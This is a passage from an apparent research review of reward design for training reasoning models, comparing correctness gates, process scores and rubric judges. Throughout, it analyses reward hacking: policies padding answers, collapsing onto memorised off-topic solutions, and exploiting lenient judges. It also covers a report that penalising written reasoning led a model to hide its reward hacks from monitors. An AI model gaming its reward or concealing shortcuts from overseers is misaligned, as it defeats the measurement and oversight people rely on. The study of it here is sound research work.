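Removing the gate lowered performance by 6.1 points with step credits and by 16.7 points with the product of step scores. In both cases the policy then trained on process scores alone, so the drops show that keeping the verifier helps. They don't show whether using the two signals one at a time helps, which would require a comparison with a reward that mixes them.

Agrawal and colleagues tested a fixed mixture of the two signals by adding λ times the outcome reward to every step's process score, on every prompt, with weights from 0 to 1. Larger weights brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. They conclude that a gate is better than a fixed mixture. However, their mixture is awkward if each step's reward is added to those of all later steps, as in VeriGate. The first step of a correct solution then receives the outcome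 reward once for every step in the solution, which means ten times in a ten-step solution but only three times in a three-step one. A mixture that rewards correctness once per solution might have done better.

The best evidence for using process scores in failed groups comes from an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. They collected 2,969 MATH problems on which the smaller model still failed every time after one pass of GRPO, then trained new policies on only these problems. The average over the six benchmarks was 14.9% with the outcome reward, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. Process scores helped, and most of the benefit didn't depend on how VeriGate assigned credit to steps.

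### PROGRS: subtracting the average score of the wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use process scores in every group. Their method, PROGRS, adds them after normalizing correctness:

A = A_out + λs̃

For a correct answer, s̃ is the process score. For a wrong one, it is the process score minus the average score of the wrong answers in the group. In one example, the task was to maximize a fraction in four variables. The policy assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The reasoning was tidy and scored 0.736, but the group's wrong answers averaged 0.643, so the bonus s̃ was only 0.093.

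Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried centering the correct answers too in preliminary experiments, and performance fell. They explain that centering narrows the gap between correct and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is correct, A_out is 0. If the correct answers are left uncentered and their scores are positive, training reinforces all of them, the better-scored ones more strongly, whereas PAPO would discourage those that score below the average.

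PROGRS also doesn't divide the process scores by their standard deviation, so small differences stay small and λ keeps its effect in groups where all answers are correct or all are wrong. But training can still reinforce a wrong answer despite the centering. If one of eight rollouts is correct, each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.38, and with λ = 1, a wrong answer with a process score 0.4 above the wrong answers' average gets a positive total advantage.

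Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the centering reduces noise without changing the expected update. Their proof relies on the gradients of the log-probabilities averaging to zero over everything the policy might produce, but they don't average to zero over the wrong answers alone. The average gradient over wrong answers points toward making them more likely, and centering removes a push in that direction. So centering does change the expected update, and that is a better reason to use it than noise reduction.

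The experiments used a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and eight rollouts per problem. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO with the outcome reward | 30.7 |
| PROGRS without centering | 32.2 |
| PROGRS without the penalty for uneven scores | 32.5 |
| PROGRS | 35.6 |

The penalty in the third row lowers a solution's score when neighboring steps get very different scores. It contributed nearly as much as the centering. In a separate comparison with four rollouts, subtracting the whole group's average gave 29.2%, while PROGRS gave 34.4%, which supports treating correct and wrong answers differently.

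The benefit is less clear for a larger policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did best on three benchmarks, but one run trained on the outcome reward scored 66.0% on AMC, compared with 57.0% for PROGRS. That run and PROGRS had practically the same average.

### Choosing which rollouts to train on

A method can also leave process scores out of the advantage altogether. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use them only to decide which rollouts to train on. Their method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. It keeps the correct rollouts with the highest average step scores, along with either a random selection of the wrong rollouts or those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains on the selected rollouts using only the outcome reward.

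PROF keeps as even a mix of correct and wrong answers as it can. If six of eight rollouts are correct and it keeps four, it chooses the best two correct ones and both wrong ones. Each correct answer it keeps then has an advantage of +1, up from 0.58 in the full group. The four correct answers it drops have no effect on training. PROF therefore never discourages a correct answer, however poor its reasoning looks, but it also gives no signal when all the answers are correct or all are wrong.

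Ye and colleagues tested the selection by having Claude check 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct answers. Discarding the lower-scored half of the correct answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. About two-thirds of the discarded answers were therefore sound. PROF wastes these sound answers, but under PAPO the same scores would have counted against many of them.

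The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The plain sum adds the average step score to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Plain sum | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, selecting correct answers by score | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, selecting both kinds by score | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

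Adding the same kind of score to the correctness reward lowered accuracy for all three models, while using it as a filter usually raised accuracy. Applying the filter only to correct answers was safer, since it helped every model. Ye and colleagues also tried ranking all rollouts together, which did worst of all the variants. Wrong solutions often contain many correct steps, so a common ranking discards too many wrong solutions.

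PROF uses more computation than ordinary GRPO because it generates and scores rollouts that it then discards. When Ye and colleagues gave GRPO a similar amount of computation, PROF's gains were still almost two points larger. PROF also had less flawed reasoning among correct answers, though only slightly, at 6% compared with 8% under GRPO.

### Ranking by correctness first and quality second

Pronesti and colleagues replace standardization with a ranking. Their method, G3PO, sorts a group's rollouts by correctness and uses the process score only to order rollouts with the same verdict. It then spaces the advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

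A = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1)

Rollouts that tie on both correctness and reasoning score each get the average of their ranks. In the prime-number problem, A gets an advantage of 2, D gets 0.67, and the two wrong answers get −0.67 and −2. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and the advantages stay between −2 and 2 however extreme the scores are.

G3PO averaged 42.1% on the seven mathematics benchmarks where GDPO had averaged 37.6%. GRPO with the outcome reward averaged 37.4%, and the best weighted sum, which weighted correctness four times as heavily as the process score, averaged 39.5%. Ranking alone doesn't explain the difference, because ranking by correctness without the process score averaged only 36.0%. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to giving the verifier strict priority. All the mathematics results come from a single training seed.

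But the ranking preserves only the order of the answers. Suppose one rollout in eight is correct. It gets 2, and the wrong answers get 1.43, 0.86, 0.29 and so on down to −2. Training then reinforces three wrong answers, one of them quite strongly, whereas GRPO with the outcome reward would discourage all seven. If seven answers are correct, training discourages three of them. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the process score alone determines where each falls between 2 and −2.

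When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times the usual number of steps, the policy learned to score higher on the process reward model without becoming more accurate. The average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, while accuracy slipped from 78.1% to 77.6%. With a sum of the two rewards, the process score rose more, from 0.65 to 0.91, and accuracy fell further, from 76.4% to 74.8%.

### Sending each answer to one teacher

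Jang and colleagues take the idea of turns further by not combining rewards at all. They first train separate specialist models, for example one for correct and well-reasoned answers and one for brevity. A student model then generates its own rollouts. For each rollout, one specialist corrects the student by supplying target probabilities for every token.

A fixed order of priorities determines which specialist handles an answer. A wrong answer goes to the specialist for correctness. A correct answer whose reasoning scores below the group's average goes to the specialist for reasoning. A correct answer with good enough reasoning but above-average length goes to the specialist for brevity. An answer that passes every check stays as it is. Because the correctness check doesn't depend on the other answers in the group, a group with only wrong answers still gets a full correction. A reward based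 on comparing verdicts could not provide this.

A low-priority specialist might still push the student away from correct answers. The method therefore removes any part of that specialist's correction that points against a higher-priority specialist. If the correction is (1, −1) and the higher-priority specialist pulls toward (0, 1), the method removes the second component and leaves (1, 0).

With two specialists, the student's accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 71.1% to 74.5%, about the same as the better specialist's 74.4%. Jang and colleagues report this as retaining 102.9% of the specialist's gain, compared with 70.0% for the correctness-gated reward. The student's lead over the gated reward is only about 1.1 points, and the uncertainty on each figure is around half a point.

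The order of priorities matters more when there are more specialists. With four, assigning them to rollouts at random lowered accuracy below the starting model's. Following the order retained 54.0% of the gain, and also removing conflicting corrections raised this to 90.6%. The student barely improved at the goals lower on the list, and got slightly worse at checking its work and at reasoning efficiently. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can leave later specialists with too few answers, since they receive only those that passed every earlier check.

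## Does a correctness gate stop models from gaming the quality score?

Gates, bounds, decaying weights and separate normalization all limit how much a policy can gain by exploiting a flawed scorer. Whether a gate is enough depends on whether the policy exploits the scorer on wrong answers or correct ones. A policy can earn quality points on wrong answers with reasoning that scores well but doesn't solve the problem. It can also reach the correct answer and embellish the reasoning to raise its score.

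In a plain sum, c + λq, raising q by 0.1 always adds 0.1λ to the reward. In a gated bonus, c + λcq, it adds 0.1λ if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. With a hard gate, a model therefore can't earn reward by gaming the quality score on wrong answers, as long as the verifier marks them wrong. On correct answers, the incentive to game the score is the same as without a gate.

Rollout D from the prime-number problem reached 77 because its errors cancelled. With a quality score of 0.3, it had an advantage of 0.60 under the weighted product at λ = 0.5, while the sound rollout A had 1.33. If the policy learned to add headings and a confident closing check, and the scorer then gave D 0.9, the same as A, both rollouts would get an advantage of 1.00. D's list of primes would still be wrong, but D would pass the gate because its final answer is right.

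### Training on the judge's grades alone

The most severe case of gaming occurred in a run without a verifier, in which Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on the grades of their rubric judge. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Then the responses became much longer, because the judge gave wordy answers higher grades. Accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 steps. By step 1,000, the average training reward had reached the maximum of 1.0.

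One test problem was to find all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The only solution is n = 1. Tan and colleagues sampled three responses from the collapsed policy, and all three began sensibly by checking small cases. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, each switched to an unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors, solved it, and gave 2 as the final answer. They conclude that the policy had memorized a short, tidy solution that the judge would rate highly, and used it when it couldn't solve a problem. The rubric assigns 0 to any solution that doesn't address the problem, so the judge was not applying its own criteria.

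Multiplying the grade by correctness prevented the collapse, but it both introduced the verifier and stopped rewarding wrong answers. Adding the grade and correctness together would also have introduced the verifier.

### The same score with and without a gate

A control experiment in the same paper separates the two changes. Tan and colleagues kept the verifier's advantage throughout but replaced the judge's grade with response length, which a policy can easily increase. In one run, length counted for every answer, and in another, only for correct ones. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench for a matched set of runs, so the figures differ slightly from the paper's main results.

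| Signal added to correctness | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |
| Length, correct answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Random grades, correct answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Judge's grade, correct answers only (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |

The collapse to 1.7% follows from adding the outcome and length advantages. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one wrong answer is far longer than the other seven, which are equal in length. The long wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1 and a length advantage of +2.65, for a total of +1.65. Each correct answer gets 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so training reinforces the long wrong answer more than any correct one. If length counts only for correct answers, the long wrong answer stays at −1.

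This is the best evidence that a gate works against gaming on wrong answers, because both runs used the same verifier and score. The researchers report only one run of each kind, but a gap of almost 39 points is too large to be chance. Length is an extreme case, though, because it is usually easier to raise than a learned score. An ungated learned score may therefore do less harm.

### Direct addition in ReCode

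Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a learned score. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter coding model for 500 steps with each of three rewards, all of which included the verifier, and tracked accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

With direct addition, the quality score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while accuracy stalled. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and accuracy kept improving. The soft gate, which multiplies the quality score by the share of tests passed, did better than direct addition but worse than the hard gate. Under the soft gate, a program that passes nine of ten tests can earn up to 0.9 for its reasoning. A correct program still earns more, at least 1, but a policy that keeps failing the last test can raise its reward by improving its explanation instead of fixing the program.

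The accuracy results are more informative than the score curves. If the curve for the hard gate shows the reward after gating, it includes a 0 for every wrong program, so it can't rise above the share of programs that are correct. It would look moderate even if the policy had learned to get the highest possible quality score every time.

It is also unclear why accuracy stalled after the score had saturated. When every rollout scores 1.0, the bonus is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages, leaving only the outcome reward. The policy may have learned behaviors in the first 50 steps that limited its accuracy later, or GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have kept magnifying tiny differences between wrong programs. Fan and colleagues tested neither explanation.

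### A search agent that looked better as it got worse

Verma describes gaming of a rule-based score. The search agent's first reward simply added the answer's F1 score to the behavior terms that Verma later put behind a gate. One of these terms, the grounding bonus, compared the answer's words with the retrieved passages. An agent asked who discovered radium could therefore retrieve a passage about Marie Curie that mentions Paris, answer "Paris", and score well on grounding.

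At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward was about 0.50 and the grounding measure was 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong outputs. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the reward's structure was at fault, because the agent could always earn some mix of bonuses without a correct answer, whatever the weights.

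These runs come from one practitioner, whose account isn't entirely consistent. The practitioner writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question. In a later ablation, an agent trained on an ungated sum did worse than the gated version but didn't collapse, so the missing gate may explain the drop in accuracy better than it explains the breakdown at step 1,302.

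### VeriGate's test with a second scorer

If a policy has learned the quirks of one scorer, its answers should get higher scores from that scorer than from another. Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to compare VeriGate with a policy trained on the product of step scores, without a gate or a verifier. They graded both policies' answers with the process reward model used in training and with Math-Shepherd, another process reward model that neither policy had trained on.

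| Policy | Training scorer | Outside scorer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores, no gate | 0.5081 | 0.0331 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.2011 | 0.1424 | 1.6% |

The two scorers ranked the policies in opposite orders. The training scorer rated the ungated policy about 2.5 times as high as VeriGate, while the outside scorer rated VeriGate about 4.3 times as high as the ungated policy. This reversal is more informative than the gap between the two scorers' ratings of the same policy, because they may use the scale differently. Neither policy was more accurate, so the ungated policy's high scores from the training scorer came from something other than correct solutions.

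Agrawal and colleagues also examined the ungated policy's wrong answers that got high scores from the training scorer. These answers had more words and more steps than the low-scoring wrong answers, and they used certain stock words of style and structure disproportionately often.

However, this test shows little about gates. More than 98% of the answers were wrong, and VeriGate's gate turns on the process scores when every answer in a group is wrong. At a success rate of 1.6%, at least 88% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so VeriGate was also learning from process scores most of the time. Its better result on the outside scorer probably comes from how it assigns credit to individual steps. The sample also has too few correct answers for the averages to show whether either policy had learned to make the reasoning behind those answers look better than it was.

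### How far to trust a judge on correct answers

Gaming on correct answers becomes a larger concern as training succeeds, because the policy learns from the judge's scores in more groups. Tan and colleagues found that the share of groups in which PAPO's quality score had any effect grew from about 30% to 70% during training.

To check the judge, three annotators graded each of 500 answers to MATH-500 problems without knowing the judge's grade, and the majority decided. On the 332 correct answers, the judge agreed with the majority 94.6% of the time. Giving every correct answer full marks would have matched the majority 72% of the time. The judge graded too high in 13 of the 18 disagreements, which is the kind of error a policy could learn to exploit.

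The judge agreed with the annotators on 91.2% of the 500 answers, correct and wrong, but these all came from the model before any reinforcement learning. A judge that is accurate on such answers can still fail on those that a policy finds by searching for high grades. For example, a policy trained on the same judge's grades alone ended up solving vector exercises that nobody had asked for.

It is hard to tell whether PAPO's policy learned to check its work more often or to add sentences that look like checks. It used phrases about checking its answers about twice as often as the policy trained on the outcome reward. In the sample graded by people, the judge gave correct answers with such a phrase an average of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for other correct answers. The annotators' averages were 0.86 and 0.83, so the judge's preference for these answers was close to theirs.

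The control that used length as the score comes closer to testing for gaming on correct answers. When length counted only for correct answers, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%, below the 43.0% of the policy trained on correctness alone. A gated score can therefore lower accuracy. But accuracy was even lower, at 37.4%, with random grades, which offer nothing to exploit. The decline under the length score may therefore come from adding an uninformative signal to the update rather than from gaming.

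In the longer training run by Pronesti and colleagues, the process score rose while accuracy slipped, which hints at gaming. They rank answers by correctness first, but they also use the process score to rank the wrong answers, so the averages don't show whether the increase came from correct or wrong answers.

### Rubrics without a verifier

More detailed evidence comes from tasks that have no verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge model decided which ones an answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies that were not used in training graded the same answers.

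The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. Their exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit counts toward the rate only if every panel model rejects it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

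| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |

By the end of training, the policy trained with the weak judge was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

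The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might credit an answer that gave only a drug's dose when the criterion also required its side effects. The judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

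Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them:

gap = log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given the question and criteria)

The gap, averaged over tokens and answers, is usually negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being prompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's grades peaked. The weak judge's own grades kept rising almost to the end, so someone watching only those grades would have had no reason to stop training.

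### When the rubric itself is the weakness

A stronger judge reduced the false credits, but the answers still got worse in other ways. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

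Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria were lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A policy can score well on such criteria by saying more. They present this as a correlation, and they trained only one policy in each setting.

A policy whose answers are all correct is in a similar position, because the verifier scores them all the same and only the judge's grades differ. Two differences should make gaming milder in mathematics and code. The final answer has to stay correct, which limits how far the reasoning can drift. A rubric like Tan and colleagues' also lowers the grade for errors and omissions, so adding material isn't enough to get full marks. But the gate doesn't prevent padding or stop a policy from covering a gap in the reasoning with a confident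 sentence that the judge accepts as a derivation.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed access to the reasoning, the frequency of these terms stayed about the same throughout.

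Like a penalty on written reasoning, a quality bonus makes the reward depend on what the policy writes, so either can change the text without changing how the policy reaches its answers. But a penalty for mentioning shortcuts directly encourages the policy to hide them, while a quality bonus covers the whole solution and can reward real improvements, such as adding a missing case or correcting a step.

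The bonus can still teach the policy to hide its guesses if the judge gives lower scores to solutions that admit guessing. Suppose one correct solution labels 77 as a guess, and another presents the same guess as the result of a plausible derivation. The gate allows the bonus for both because both answers are correct, so if the judge scores the second higher, training favors hiding the guess.

### A test restricted to correct answers

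To measure how much gaming remains despite a gate, researchers would need a grader not used in training to score only the correct answers, before and after training. Two recent papers on open-ended tasks use methods that could help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show when a policy starts to exploit one.

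A test for gated rewards could combine the two.

1. Train three policies from the same starting model. One gets the outcome reward, one gets a hard-gated quality score, and one gets the same gated score from a judge with a planted bias, such as a higher grade for any solution that ends with a particular stock sentence.
2. At regular checkpoints, sample answers to a fixed set of new problems and keep only the correct ones.
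3. Compare the policies on problems that all of them solve. A stronger policy also solves harder problems, where sound solutions may be longer and messier, so its average grade could change for that reason alone.
4. Have the training judge, an outside judge and human experts grade the reasoning, without telling the experts which policy wrote it.

The sample would need about 900 correct answers from each policy to detect a drop in sound solutions from 85% to 80%, by the usual standards of statistical power. With 332, the size of Tan and colleagues' check, one could reliably detect only drops of about eight percentage points or more. Training would also need to run for thousands of steps, since gaming often appears late.

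If the experts' grades rise along with the training judge's, the gated score is improving the reasoning. If only the training judge's grades rise, and they rise more than under the outcome reward, the policy is gaming the score on correct answers. The policy with the planted bias shows whether the test can detect gaming. If the stock sentence spreads through that policy's correct answers and the outside grades don't reveal it, then finding no gaming in the ordinary gated policy would be weak evidence that there is none.

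## Does the quality score raise accuracy, and why do the results conflict?

A quality score may not raise accuracy even if the policy never games it, and published results disagree about whether it helps. In HaPRL, multiplying correctness by quality gave the main model an average accuracy of 44.26%, compared with 33.98% for the outcome reward. The same product, which Tan and colleagues used as a baseline for PAPO, reached 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the outcome reward. That gap is about three of the benchmark's 674 problems. In a separate set of runs, Tan and colleagues' outcome-reward baseline peaked at 45.0%, so a 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

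Results for rewards without a gate also conflict. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models started at 33.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and reached 53.8% with an outcome reward and 63.7% with a process reward alone. Tan and colleagues' policy, however, collapsed when it trained only on a judge's grades. Easier problems may explain part of the difference, since Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness less well on OlympiadBench than on easier problems. But difficulty doesn't explain why a mix of 10% process reward and 90% outcome reward reached only 49.3% on GSM8K, less than the outcome reward alone.

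### Testing PAPO's explanation

Tan and colleagues argue that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference between them dominates the product's normalization and suppresses the quality signal. The product and PAPO give identical advantages in all-correct groups, so any difference between the two methods must come from how they treat mixed groups.

For a group with two correct answers, graded 1 and 0.5, and two wrong ones, the product's rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.415. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of PAPO and two of its ablations. It also gives each method's best accuracy on OlympiadBench with the 7-billion-parameter model.

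| Method | Correct, graded 1 | Correct, graded 0.5 | Each wrong answer | Gap between correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 46.3% |
| Product | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 1.21 | 46.7% |
| PAPO, quality at half weight | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | about 48% |
| PAPO, quality standardized over all rollouts | 2.51 | 1.30 | −1.90 | 1.21 | 49.6% |
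| PAPO | 2.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 51.3% |

The suppression is real but partial. Let *f* be the share of correct answers in the group, and let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of their grades. PAPO divides differences in quality by √v. The product divides them by the standard deviation of all the rewards, so its gap is PAPO's gap multiplied by

√(v / (fv + f(1 − f)m²))

This factor is 0.60 in the example. In a mixed group of eight where one correct answer is graded 0.5 and the other correct answers are graded 1, it is between 0.43 and 0.72. The product therefore keeps roughly half of PAPO's quality signal in mixed groups and all of it in all-correct groups.

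The half-weight ablation casts doubt on whether that loss explains the product's poor result. It has about the same quality signal as the product in mixed groups and only half as much in all-correct groups, yet it scored higher. It was about 3 points below PAPO's 51.3%, while the product was 4.6 points below.

The other ablation, a more precise test, standardizes the grades over all rollouts, counting each wrong answer's grade as 0. These values are the same as the product's rewards, so this variant adds the product's advantage to the outcome advantage. The gap in advantage between any two correct answers in a group is therefore the same as under the product. Accuracy was still 2.9 points higher, a difference that a weak quality signal can't account for.

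One possible cause is the balance between groups. Under the product, the advantages in an all-correct group, where only the judge's grades differ, have the same variance as those in a mixed group. In the example, the mixed group's variance is 3.8 times that of an all-correct group when quality is standardized over all rollouts, and 4.5 times at half weight. The product may therefore give the judge's grades too much weight once most answers are correct. The size of the gap probably also matters, since PAPO has the largest gap and the best result even though its ratio is only 1.5. Tan and colleagues report no spread for the ablation runs, so this remains a hypothesis.

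Liu and colleagues find that separate normalization preserves more distinct levels of advantage than normalizing a sum, which gives it some support. With three grades, however, the product merges only two cases, correct answers graded 0 and wrong answers. The judge gave a 0 to only 11 of 332 sampled correct answers to MATH-500 problems. PAPO also discourages correct answers graded 0. If four of eight answers are correct, and one of those four is graded 0 and the other three are graded 1, the correct answer graded 0 has an advantage of −0.77 under the product and −0.73 under PAPO.

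In ReCode, Fan and colleagues normalized a gated bonus together with the outcome reward and still improved on the outcome reward alone in both code and mathematics. For the perfect-square problem, their scorer gave 0.22 to reasoning that considered negative numbers and 0.06 to reasoning that didn't. If two correct rollouts had those scores in a group with two wrong ones, their advantages would differ by only 0.28. The same scorer also helped Qwen3-4B, a policy from another model generation, solve 60 of 166 recent programming problems instead of 54.

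### What PAPO's controls rule out

Nonzero advantages in all-correct groups don't by themselves explain PAPO's gain. Random grades also produce nonzero advantages in these groups, but training with them did worse than training with the outcome reward alone. Tan and colleagues got a similar result with five random levels instead of three.

The random control disturbs more groups than the real judge does, which makes the comparison less fair. Eight random grades almost never all agree, so they disturb nearly every all-correct group, while the judge often gives all the correct answers to a problem the same grade. Shuffling the judge's own grades, as Gwak and Ritter suggest for their scores, would be a fairer comparison. HaPRL's test with shuffled traces is roughly similar, and it also ended below the outcome reward.

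A preference for long correct answers can't explain the whole gain either, because using length as the score raised accuracy by only about two points, and only temporarily. That preference could still contribute, since PAPO's own responses on OlympiadBench grew to about 4,600 tokens.

PAPO's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.7% with a stronger judge and a new rubric, which suggests that the information in the grades matters. The new judge had 120 billion parameters instead of 20 billion, and the new rubric had five levels instead of three. The new rubric also reserved 0 for wrong conclusions and responses that ignore the question, and would give 0.25 to a correct answer whose reasoning doesn't support it. Any of these three changes could have helped, and Tan and colleagues didn't test the product with the new judge.

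A scorer's strength may matter less when the scorer only selects which rollouts to train on. Ye and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter process reward model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. PROF's average accuracy fell from 51.7% to 51.0% or 50.5%, depending on the version, but stayed above the outcome reward's 49.9%.

PAPO's original judge was probably good enough to help, since it agreed closely with human graders on correct answers. Reversing the order of the reference solution and the policy's response also left 98.2% of its grades unchanged. But the human check used only one response per problem, so it didn't test whether the judge could rank several correct answers to the same problem, which PAPO and the product both require. A judge could agree with people about which problems tend to produce flawed solutions and still rank the solutions to any one problem badly.

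The evidence for PAPO's gain over the outcome reward is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Adding PAPO's quality advantage to three alternatives to GRPO raised OlympiadBench accuracy by 2.6, 3.4 and 4.1 points. PAPO with four rollouts per problem also beat the outcome reward with eight. The product's failure has been shown with only one model and one judge.

### Why HaPRL's product may have done better

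Chen and colleagues score each search with a weighted average of five numbers between 0 and 1, so ties should be rare. The three-level grades used in mathematics tie often. The judge gave full marks to 74% of the correct answers in the human check. If grades were independent, every answer would get full marks in about 9% of all-correct groups of eight. The real share is probably higher, because some problems leave little room for error. Ties can't explain the difference between the product and PAPO, because they remove the quality signal from the same all-correct groups under both methods, but they could explain why the product gained more in HaPRL.

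However, finer scores don't help in mixed groups if they are close together. If two correct searches score 0.87 and 0.77 and two others fail, the product's advantages are 1.12, 0.88, −1.00 and −1.00. The gap of 0.24 between the correct searches is a fifth of the gap in the PAPO example. If such a small gap made the product useless, HaPRL should have struggled more than Tan and colleagues' baseline did. A finer scale can also be worse, since yes-or-no verdicts worked better than continuous scores in SAIL-RL.

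The information the score is based on may matter more than the score's scale. Chen and colleagues trained the same model with several substitutes for the human trace.

| Basis for the quality score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 33.98% |
| Fixed bonus for each crop that isn't nearly a repeat | 35.72% |
| Judge with written criteria but no reference | 36.41% |
| Share of the annotator's evidence box that the search covered | 38.61% |
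| Judge with a search path written by a strong model | 39.85% |
| Judge with a human trace | 44.26% |

Accuracy rose as the reference described more of a good search. When Chen and colleagues altered 10% of the recorded pauses and mouse movements, accuracy with the human traces was still 41.74%. Without a reference, the product's gain was 2.43 points, much closer to the small gain in mathematics. But Tan and colleagues' judge also had a reference solution, so having a reference doesn't explain why the two experiments differ. The judge may get more information about a visual question from a human search than about a mathematics problem from a worked solution.

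HaPRL's advantage also depended on the starting point, and was smaller when the initial training on examples did less damage. Chen and colleagues didn't test that better starting point with the judge that had no reference, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would have remained.

The studies also differ in task and length of training. In a visual search, a model can look in the wrong place and still guess a short answer correctly, so a correct answer may be weaker evidence of a good search than of a sound long derivation. HaPRL's main runs lasted only 69 batches of 48 prompts, while Tan and colleagues trained for more than 1,000 batches of 128. A quality score could help early in training and stop helping later.

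Chen and colleagues proposed the product as their method, while Tan and colleagues used it as a baseline for theirs. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning the method they propose, which could also unintentionally widen the conflict between the results.

### Better answers and better reasoning

A quality score can improve reasoning without improving accuracy. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports an example outside mathematics, in which one model calls specialist sub-agents and is rewarded for both the final outcome and its choice of agents. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the combined reward raised the accuracy of those choices from 0.082 under the outcome reward alone to 0.455, while outcome accuracy stayed at about 0.73. The combined reward did improve outcome accuracy over outcome-only training in four of six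 settings, which covered two arrangements of agents and three model sizes.

The quality of the sub-agents' evidence also improved, although the process reward scored only which agents the model called. This is more convincing than a rise in the rewarded measure, because training did not directly reward the policy for inflating the evidence scores.

Most studies of gated or learned scores measure quality with a model, and often with one that had a part in training.

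| Study | Accuracy, outcome reward → quality score | Reasoning, outcome reward → quality score | Source of the reasoning measure |
|---|---|---|---|
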